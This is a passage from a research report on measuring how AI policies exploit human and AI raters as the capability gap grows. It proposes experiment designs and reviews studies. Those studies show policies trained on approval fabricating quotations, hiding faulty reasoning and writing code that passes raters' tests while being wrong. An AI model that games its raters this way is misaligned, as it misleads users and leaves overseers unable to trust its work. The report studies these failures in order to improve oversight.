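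As Leike proposes, the critic in the assisted cells should come from the same generation of models as the policy. The difference between the stronger and weaker policy then gives the fixed-rater slope when raters are unassisted, and the assisted slope when they have a critic that improves along with the policy.

Researchers train a fresh copy of the policy in every cell, using only that cell's ratings. Each cell with human raters needs its own reward model, and those raters then rate a sample of answers from before and after training. Without these final ratings, researchers could not tell whether the policy had fooled the raters or only the reward model. Wen and colleagues took two precautions worth copying. They did not tell raters which version of the model had written an answer, and they showed each rater a given question only once.

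Finally, the experiment uses the same gold labels in every cell. If experts checked the novices' cells but the professionals' cells were checked against a weaker answer key, a difference between cells might come from the checking.

### Why the policy has to learn from each rater

Having every kind of rater score the same set of answers would take much less work, but it would measure how easily each rater errs, which can be quite different from what a model learns when trained against that rater.

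Suppose two raters each accept 30 of the same 100 wrong answers. The first errs at random, and the second accepts any wrong answer that cites a source, as 30 of these do. The raters look equally good on this fixed set, but their error rates differ once a policy is trained against each. The first rater still accepts about 30% of wrong answers. The second rater's policy learns to cite sources, and if 90% of its wrong answers then include a citation, the rater accepts 90% of them.

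Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that testing an AI judge on fixed answers shows which flaws it accepts, but not how often a policy will produce them. Kenton and colleagues similarly contrast their work with earlier studies that evaluated debate without training on it, and report that debate's main benefit emerged as training went on.

Rating fixed answers is useful after training, when each rater can score the answers that fooled the others. An answer exploits a blind spot particular to the rater it was trained against if it fools only that rater, but it may exploit something that makes the task hard to check if it fools them all. When Wang gave answers that had fooled one family of judges to a judge from another family, the deception only partly carried over.

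### Controls

Some runs should use the gold labels as the reward, with everything else unchanged. If accuracy stays flat under a rater's reward, the rater may be the cause, or the policy may have been unable to improve further in so short a run. In Wang's control runs, the larger policy improved under gold labels but the smaller one showed no detectable gain, so the smaller policy's flat accuracy under the AI judges was not specific to those judges.

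The cells also need equal optimization pressure, but training steps and KL measure it differently. In Wang's first runs, fooling a strong judge took roughly 3 to 4.5 times as many training steps as fooling a weak one, but only about 2.5 times as much KL. Researchers should therefore save the policy at intervals and compare cells at the same KL as well as at the same step. Cells with human raters also need equal numbers of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit in which the gain depends on the smaller of the KL budget and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, with a KL budget of 10, a cell with 1,000 comparisons (log M of about 6.9) would level off sooner than one with 100,000 (about 11.5), even if its raters were just as good.

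A dose-response experiment could follow the simple design Gao and colleagues used. They varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons.

Differences in question difficulty can also mislead. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited their judges only on hard questions, which they defined as those the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. A cell could therefore look safe only because its questions were easier. An experiment with two policies can't keep both the questions and their difficulty the same, because a question that is hard for the weaker policy may be easy for the stronger one. It is probably best to report one comparison on the same questions and another on questions matched for difficulty.

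Lyu and colleagues also included a judge that earlier training runs had exploited and one that was almost never fooled. If the experiment detects no exploitation of the vulnerable judge, it is probably not sensitive enough, and if it detects a lot of exploitation of the robust judge, something is wrong with the measurement.

To separate the effect of the gap from that of the rater's own quality, the experiment needs conditions with equal gaps but raters of different quality. Suppose a policy that solves 40% of problems trains against a rater who solves 30%, and a policy that solves 70% trains against a rater who solves 60%, so the gap is 10 points in both cases. If only the gap matters, exploitation should be equal. If the weaker pair shows more exploitation, then improving both sides by the same amount reduces it, and the gap cannot be the whole explanation.

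Every cell needs several runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the questions and the answers the policy tries. In one of Wang's cells, four runs used the same policy and judge. One passed a preset threshold for exploitation at step 119. The other three had not passed it when they ended, at step 150 or 250. A researcher with only one of these runs could have concluded either that this policy and judge lead to exploitation or that they don't.

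### Measuring the gap

The crudest measure is the parameter ratio. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Wang divides the judge's count by the policy's. A judge with 3 billion parameters and a policy with half a billion give a ratio of about 6. Parameter counts are easy to look up, but the ratio doesn't apply to people, and models of the same size can differ a lot in ability.

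The difference in solve rate is closer to what the capability gap means:

gap = policy's solve rate − rater's solve rate.

On QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues' model scored 59.2% and their participants 48.6%, a gap of 10.6 points. On MMLU both scored 57.2%, so the gap was zero, but it becomes 8.4 points if the model's score is its best of 20 attempts. Whether there is a gap on MMLU therefore depends on how the model is run. The gap can also be measured for assisted raters. With the model's help, participants scored 76.8% on QuALITY, which makes the gap −17.6 points.

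Its weakness is that raters have to judge answers, and someone who can't solve a problem may still recognize a wrong solution. Wang's third measure uses judging ability directly, in the form of the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is how often a judge gives the higher score to the correct answer when one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a judge that always scores correct answers higher. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for people who report how confident they are, as Wen and colleagues asked their raters to do on a five-point scale.

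The measure is

gap = logit(judge AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches differences near 0 and 1, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change in the logit than going from 50% to 51%. One of Wang's judges had an AUC of 0.844 on the answers of a policy that was right 33% of the time. The two logits are ln(0.844/0.156) = 1.69 and ln(0.33/0.67) = −0.71, so the gap is 2.40.

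In Wang's comparisons, this number measures the rater's advantage, so it is larger when the judge is stronger. That is the reverse of the capability gap as this report uses the term. When the same judge faced a policy that was right 61% of the time, its AUC was 0.808 and the measure fell to 0.99, both because the policy had improved and because its answers had become somewhat harder to tell apart. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, because recognizing correct answers and producing them are different skills.

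I would not rely on any one of these.

 A study that reports both the solve-rate difference and the judge's AUC lets readers see whether a result depends on the choice.

### Measuring exploitation

Only a rise during training counts as exploitation, so every measure should start from the policy's first step. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that this also helps when a judge has a fixed bias, because the bias shifts the judge's whole curve by a constant and so cannot create or hide a change during training.

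The simplest measure is the change in the false-positive rate, FPR − FPR₀, where FPR₀ is the rate before training. It has a ceiling problem. A rater who already accepts 70% of wrong answers can get worse by at most 30 points, while a rater who accepts 10% can get worse by 90. Wang therefore uses the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

which is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. Against the judge with an AUC of 0.844, the false-positive rate went from 0.265 to 0.86, so h = 0.595 / 0.735, or about 0.81. Before training this judge rejected 73.5% of wrong answers, and training removed about four-fifths of that protection.

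Comparing h across judges is fair only if they accept the same share of correct answers before training, since a judge that accepts nearly everything will have a high false-positive rate from the start. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers.

Two numbers summarize how h develops. Onset measures how fast the policy learns to fool the judge. It is the first training step at which h reaches a chosen level, such as 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h late in training (Wang used steps 101 to 150), and it measures how far the policy gets. The level chosen for onset matters because h may never reach 0.5 with a judge whose plateau is 0.4.

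Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Kenton and colleagues count a fall during training as reward hacking. The formula uses all four numbers, so the value also falls if the judge starts rejecting correct answers. A fall is therefore a good general warning sign, but it doesn't always mean that the policy has learned to pass off wrong answers as correct.

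*SeekJudge* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate computers, reports an even simpler measure, the rise in the judge's pass rate minus the rise in the pass rate under a rule-based check. This needs only two totals. But the difference can grow harmlessly, for instance if the policy learns to present its correct work more clearly and the judge stops rejecting it by mistake.

The earlier example of 100 answers, in which accepted wrong answers rose from 12 to 26 out of 40, gives these values:

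| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 30% | 65% |
| Fooled fraction h | 0 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Approval minus accuracy | 6 points | 20 points |

Long answers to open questions are rarely just right or wrong, so developers often grade them with a rubric, a checklist of things that a good answer should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, look only at newly credited items, meaning those that the training judge accepts now but did not accept 25 training steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is

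(weight of newly credited items that all reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited items).

If the policy gains credit for 50 equally weighted items and three stronger judges all reject 20 of them, the rate is 40%. This is a conservative estimate because all three judges must agree. The rate covers only new credits, so it excludes mistakes the policy made before training. However, a judge that scores the same item differently from one check to the next will also produce unearned new credits, so the trend over training is more informative than the level.

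For tasks with answer keys, the fooled fraction is probably the best main measure, computed on questions that the policy gets wrong both before and after training. Accuracy should be reported with it so that readers can see whether the policy also improved.

### What it would cost

With three seeds, the 36 cells become 108 training runs. Rewarding both policies with gold labels, again with three seeds each, adds another six.

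If raters judge 300 wrong answers from each run, the standard error of a run's estimated false-positive rate is √(p(1 − p)/300), where p is the true rate. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.029, so the estimate would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true rate.

Differences between runs are likely to matter more. Suppose that repeated runs of the same cell have a standard deviation of 0.10. A comparison of two cells, with three runs each, then has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/3), or about 0.08, which is too large to detect most differences of interest or to rank individual cells well. The design estimates broad trends more precisely. A comparison of the two policy strengths uses 54 runs on each side and has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between the assisted and fixed-rater slopes compares four groups of 27 runs and has a standard error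 of about 0.04.

All this takes little compute with small AI models. Wang's 42 training runs and the surrounding checks took about 67 hours on A100 graphics processors, with policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters and judges of up to 8 billion. At the same rate, 108 runs would take about 170 hours. Larger models would need far more compute.

Human raters are expensive at any model size. Suppose they judge 600 answers from each finished run and 600 from each cell before training, with both correct and wrong answers included so that they don't learn to reject everything. Those 86,400 ratings would take about 10,000 hours at an average of 7 minutes each. If each of the 36 cells also needs 5,000 comparisons to fit its reward model, that adds 21,000 hours at the same rate. The total is more than 200 times the 150 hours of human work in the study by Wen and colleagues.

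Bowman and colleagues' participants earned at least $20 an hour, and at that rate the bill would be about $620,000. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, which works out to $30 to $60 an hour. At $60 an hour the bill would be nearly $1.9 million, and professionals might well ask for more.

A sensible compromise is to run the full grid with AI judges and repeat only its corners with people. The repeat would take 12 runs (the least and most capable raters, each with two policies and three seeds), a ninth of the full number. Similar results from people and AI judges at the corners would give some reason to trust the AI results in between.

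### The curves each side predicts

Imagine a graph with policy strength along the bottom and the fooled fraction after training up the side, at equal KL. One line joins the unassisted cells and another joins the assisted ones. With invented numbers, averaged over all levels of expertise and time, the two sides might predict:

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, no assistance | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
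| Pessimist, with assistance | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Optimist, no assistance | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Optimist, with assistance | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Optimists and pessimists can both accept that the unassisted line rises, but they disagree about the assisted line. The pessimist predicts that it starts a little lower and rises as fast as the unassisted line, while the optimist predicts that it slopes gently down. With these numbers, the optimist's two slopes differ by 0.15, nearly four times the standard error of 0.04, so the experiment could distinguish the two predictions. If only the rater's own quality mattered, the unassisted line would be flat, and better raters would have lower lines.

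Exploitation may not rise in a straight line as models outstrip their raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in all four oversight games studied by Engels and colleagues, success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Under the Elo formula Engels and colleagues use, an overseer's chance of losing rises by only 8 percentage points as its lead shrinks from 800 points to 400, but by 41 as the lead shrinks from 400 to zero. Losing one of these games is not the same as being exploited in training, but exploitation could follow a similar curve, and it would also rise suddenly if Steinhardt is right about a threshold. An experiment that compared only two policies, both on the flat part of the curve, would miss that rise and suggest there was nothing to worry about.

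A third policy strength could reveal such a bend without adding runs. Three levels of expertise, two time limits, two assistance settings, three policy strengths and three seeds also make 108 runs.

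## What happens when the raters are people?

Feedback training can teach a language model to fool people as well as reward models. The main evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who had people judge a policy's answers before and after training and compared the verdicts with gold labels. The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and has since drawn a serious criticism that weakens the evidence from one of its two tasks more than the other. Even if the results hold, the study compares each policy only with its own earlier version, so it can show that exploitation happens but not whether a wider capability gap increases it.

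### The tasks, the rewards and the raters

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages, which Bowman and colleagues also used. Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose one and write an argument for it. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had answered without a time limit.

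The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm puzzles. The policy wrote a Python program for each puzzle. Puzzles came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle.

None of the rewards came from the people who later judged the answers. For reading, one reward model was trained to imitate verdicts that people in an earlier experiment had given on similar arguments, without time limits. A second was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, whose users know nothing about these passages. For programming there were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how people check code. Raters mostly tried a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human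 verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person and another and only 0.49 for the full set of tests.

Both policies had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The raters were better than a casual crowd. The 35 reading raters were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and they had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. The 10 programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, worked carelessly or submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's.

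### Approval rose and correctness did not

Correctness barely changed under any of the three rewards. Everything else did:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Rater error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
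| Fooled fraction | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The last row gives the fooled fraction from the previous section, calculated from the false-positive rates. Training removed about two-fifths of the reading raters' protection against false positives and about a quarter of the programmers'. After training on the task-specific reward, the reading raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

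The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code, which may be why they held up better, but the task, the policy and the reward were also different.

The false-positive rates for each reward come from roughly 100 questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. If the verdicts are treated as independent, the standard error of each change is about 7 points, so chance variation among the questions is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. Most individual raters made more errors after training (71%, 76% and 90% under the three rewards), so a few gullible raters don't explain the rises either. People also kept trying. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. These checks don't cover differences between training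 runs, and the study reports only one trained policy for each reward.

Wen and colleagues also ran the most important control, training on the gold labels themselves. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose far less than under the flawed rewards. So the flaws in the rewards, not reinforcement learning as such, seem to have caused most of the damage. Part of the reading result, though, arose because the gold reward covered only the choice of answer. Training therefore didn't reward the policy for writing a good argument for its answer, and many raters marked themselves unsure, which counted as not approving.

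### How the policies won people over

On the reading task, the policy made up evidence both before and after training. Its fabrications were often nonsensical or irrelevant at first, and raters noticed, but they became much more plausible with training. When one question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained policy also quoted real passages selectively and hid faulty causal reasoning in tidy prose. It no longer contradicted itself, whereas the untrained policy sometimes started by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other.

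Several of these changes would be improvements if the answer were right, since readers want a consistent argument that quotes its source. But the policy learned to argue better without getting better at choosing the right answer, and that was enough to raise the false-positive rate.

On the programming task, raters usually wrote three to five tests. Wrong programs from the untrained policy typically failed the first test, while wrong programs from the trained policy could pass them all, even though the policy had never seen them. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed the rater's tests and the untrained policy's did not, although the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, and they had fewer of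 the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

People have these weaknesses before any policy is trained on their ratings. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating chatbot answers, found that depth and the number of references raised their satisfaction even when the answer's credibility was doubtful. Fluency and length also made errors easier to miss. The study didn't vary the policy or its training, so it identifies weaknesses a policy could exploit but doesn't show that any policy learned to exploit them.

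### The missing story

The criticism comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026). The three researchers had set out to build on the study and became suspicious of its code. They found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. Without it, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only reward arguments that sound right.

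During training, the policy also received only the beginning of each story, fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not. In their reproduction, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

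A policy that can't find the answer can only guess and then argue for its guess. Steinhardt's arithmetic shows that deception more easily becomes the better strategy when honest work brings less reward, and here honest work on most questions brought no extra reward. But correctness rose in the gold-label control, so if that run used the same shortened stories, the policy had some room to improve.

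The missing text also changes what the study can show about the capability gap. The policy's accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing between two options. Bowman and colleagues' participants, working alone, scored 48.6% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The policy was therefore probably worse at the task than its raters, which would make the gap negative. It is unsettling that the policy still learned to fool them, but this is not evidence about what happens as models become more capable than their raters.

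Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing story explains why the original policy learned so little. The new model, the new prompts, or both explain at least part of why accuracy stopped falling, but the researchers did not separate their effects.

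This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary RLHF leaves correctness unchanged on this task. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because nobody showed the new policy's answers to human raters. Chandna and colleagues count reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, but a policy that is right 72% of the time could still have made its wrong answers more convincing. Only measuring the false-positive rate again would settle that.

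In reply, Wen and colleagues said that the flaws were part of the design. They argued that a hurried person can't check a long article against every answer, and that the judges in the earlier experiment hadn't read the whole story either. They also pointed out that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. Their defense has some merit, since reward models often have less information than the people they imitate. But the earlier judges had other help, including marks that showed which quotations were genuine. The original paper also never discusses leaving out the story, which is just missing from an appendix's list of what the reward models received.

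The programming result is more reliable, because roughly two thirds of the puzzle descriptions were complete and the reward did depend on whether the program worked. The rest of the descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token cap on the policy's programs may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the lost readability. Nobody has published a corrected rerun of this task.

Both sides accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues question how much that incentive affects models in standard training on paid raters' judgments, and they suspect that the effects reported in the original study are much too large.

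### Does expertise protect a rater?

Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they lacked raters at different skill levels. The closest thing to a graded test of expertise varies the difficulty of the questions instead of the skill of the raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. For each misconception, one response agreed with it persuasively and another corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowd workers, paid online by the task, chose the better response in each pair and were not allowed to look anything up.

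The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. This fits the pessimists' view that people are easier to fool near the limits of their knowledge. The policy stayed the same throughout, though, so it could not learn from the workers' choices. The researchers instructed a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 attempts for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore measures how well people resist deliberate, polished persuasion, which may be stronger than what ordinary training produces.

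The difficulty scale is based on the probability that the chatbot Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. That probability was below 1% for 76% of them, so most of the scale rests on very small differences. The hardest level contains the statements with the highest probabilities, so any that are actually true would end up there. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their misconceptions may be true. One in the hardest group is that people's diets are worse than they used to be because of processed and junk food, which plenty of nutritionists might defend. Some of the workers' apparent errors at that level could therefore be errors in the gold labels.

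Sharma and colleagues also studied the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned partly from human preferences. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood above the detailed correction 45% of the time. When the correction was only a remark such as "I don't think that's right," it scored the falsehood higher 95% of the time across all difficulty levels. These figures measure the reward model's errors, not people's. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including overly positive feedback on work the user liked. But sycophancy was already present before that training began, so feedback training can't have caused all of it.

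It is less clear than it seemed in 2023 that human raters generally reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets using a measure that accounts for whether the user was right. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Preferring agreement with a correct user is not a rater error. Neither analysis involved training a policy on the comparisons.

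Few studies directly compare crowd workers with specialists. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well chatbots support users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the workers' average more closely than a typical worker agreed with the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers looked at cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This check was informal and the researchers had built the test themselves, but the result fits the wider claim in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) that automatic scorers already outperform non-expert raters in many cases.

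*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a dataset that would allow a better comparison. Two ordinary raters and two experts compared each of its 10,461 pairs of answers. The dataset as it stands varies only the rater, but someone could fit one reward model to the ordinary ratings and another to the expert ones, train a policy against each, and see which policy's mistakes people miss more often. The study itself is about detecting crowd workers who let a chatbot do their work. That problem would complicate any experiment of this kind, because some "human" ratings may come from an AI.

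### Does more time help?

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is often the first place people look for evidence on how raters' time affects their judgment, although the study never varied that time. This is the project Leike described, in which the team trained a model from the GPT-4 family on easily checked mathematics for correctness alone. Before that training, contractors with 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right from wrong. After 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, they were noticeably slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

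The model began to solve each problem several ways in the same answer, and later much of its writing was unintelligible even when the final answer was right. A fixed time limit leaves less time for each line as solutions get longer. Forty-five seconds allows three seconds a line for a 15-line solution and one second a line for a 45-line solution.

The reward did not include any rater's approval, so the policy was not exploiting anyone. A fall in raters' accuracy therefore does not by itself prove exploitation. Training for correctness does not always lower raters' accuracy, either. In the gold-label control by Wen and colleagues, the programmers became more confident and better calibrated after the model was trained. They could run the programs they were judging, while the contractors could only read.

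Kirchner and colleagues also showed people the wrong solutions that a model had learned to write to fool the project's small AI checker. Over successive rounds, as the checker also improved, people given 45 seconds got worse at spotting the flaws. The researchers describe the human test as a pilot with design faults, so it is only weak evidence that tricks that fool a weak AI judge also fool hurried people.

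Another way to help raters is to let them rate later. *RLHS* (2025) trained one policy with ordinary RLHF and another on hindsight feedback, given after a simulation of how the advice turned out. In a test with online participants, the hindsight policy did better on true usefulness and on the ratings people gave once they knew the outcome. The study retrained the policy for each kind of feedback, which few other studies have done. But it changed what raters knew, not how much time they had, and more time with a piece of advice may reveal nothing about its consequences.

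Three limited searches for preprints on 6 December 2026 found no published study that trained separate policies on ratings from people with different amounts of expertise or time and compared the resulting exploitation, though they could have missed one. A first attempt need not be expensive, because the programming reward used by Wen and colleagues already imitates a rater who tries two easy tests. Researchers could imitate more patient raters by raising the number of tests to five or ten, train a new policy at each level, and give programmers more time to judge the results as the number rises.

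## What happens when the AI judge or the model is made larger?

Recruiting people at several skill levels is slow, but AI judges come in a range of sizes, and several teams have trained policies against judges of different sizes. Larger judges have generally been harder to exploit. Enlarging the policy has had a less consistent effect. Three studies measured exploitation at more than one policy size. Two found about the same amount at every size, and the third found that larger policies went wrong sooner under one kind of judge but not under another.

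### The 2022 baseline

The experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a reward model took the place of the human raters, is still the usual point of comparison. This gold model had 6 billion parameters (6B for short), and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. When the proxy picked the best of n answers, the gold gain followed the formula given earlier, d(α − βd). Under reinforcement learning it followed

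gold gain = d(α − β log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL, α governs the early improvement and β the later damage. Since log d grows more slowly than d, the reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak. The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far.

Suppose two proxies both have α = 1, while β is 0.5 for the smaller proxy and 0.4 for the larger. Under reinforcement learning, the formula gives:

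| | Smaller proxy (β = 0.5) | Larger proxy (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 7.4 | 20 |
| Gold gain at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| Gold gain at a KL of 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 55 | 148 |

Cutting β by a fifth lets training go nearly three times as far in KL before quality starts to fall. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the real experiments with reinforcement learning, where α was nearly the same for every proxy and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Small proxies were about as useful as large ones at the start of training, but quality began to fall sooner with them. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger proxies judge answers unlike the ones they were trained on more accurately.

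The best-of-n formula, chosen using results up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), also successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). However, larger reward models did not make up for a shortage of ratings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally hard to overoptimize, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true, developers could choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers, but the 2026 experiments cast doubt on the idea.

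### Larger judges

Aouad and colleagues tried the best-of-n setup again with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They were mainly interested in the number of comparisons, M, which they raised from 600 to 300,000. At all three sizes, the highest gold gain rose in line with √log M, which grows by only about 40% over that range. Their theory predicts this pattern, and it held even when random errors flipped a third of the labels. But they didn't train a policy, so none could adapt to the proxies, which only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

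Using a larger reward model during training has sometimes helped only a little. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), a 9B policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9B reward model and to 53.5 with a 32B one. The smaller reward model gave better results on a separate test of general chat quality, perhaps because the larger one had fitted the noise in its training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, compared reward models from 7B to 72B on the same 7B policy. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with the 72B one, which also gave the best benchmark results of the series. Growing length is a common sign that a policy is exploiting its reward model, but it isn't proof, because longer answers are sometimes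 better.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using creative writing because stories have no answer key. They fine-tuned a 32B model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this model, the gold evaluator, to label story pairs, and trained judges of five sizes from 0.6B to 14B on the labels. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked a winner, and the policy was updated to make the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The gold evaluator compared stories from different points in training, and the results were used to give each version of the policy an Elo rating.

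With the policy fixed at 4B, training with larger judges led to better-rated stories. Among judges that gave only a verdict, without written reasoning, the average of a run's five best ratings was 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. At those ratings, the gold evaluator would choose the policy trained with the 14B judge over the one trained with the 4B judge about 72% of the time. The 4B judge already matched the policy in parameter count, so increasing the judge's size helped even when there was no capability gap by that measure. Judges trained to reason before answering also benefited from size, but less steadily, and the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one.

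A larger judge seems to delay exploitation more than prevent it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained judges of 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on those scores, then trained three policies of 4B to 8B against each judge. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose for a while and then fell badly. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak before it, just as a larger proxy did in 2022, but the 14B judge's policies had also deteriorated badly by the end of training. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

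So a developer who stops training near the peak gets a better policy from a bigger judge and may never see the decline. But training for much longer while watching only the judge's score may produce a bad policy with either judge.

### Weak and strong judges with a checklist

The rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues found a sharper contrast when it trained the same 7B policy on medical and scientific questions with two different judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, both grading with checklists. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical items and 76% of the scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects. The judges are different models, not two sizes of one model, so the study compares judge quality, which depends only partly on size.

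Their exploitation rate is the share of newly credited checklist items that the whole panel rejects.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The medical runs showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

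I put more weight on the upward trend under the weak judge than on the level under the strong one. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these models with human experts on a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. So when its judgments differ from the panel's, the panel may sometimes be wrong.

The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but less often. Across more than 53,000 false credits, a judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement (36%), treated something unstated as if the answer had said it (35%), or accepted something on the right topic that missed the precise point (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes in almost the same proportions, so the strong judge reduced all three kinds by a similar factor without eliminating any.

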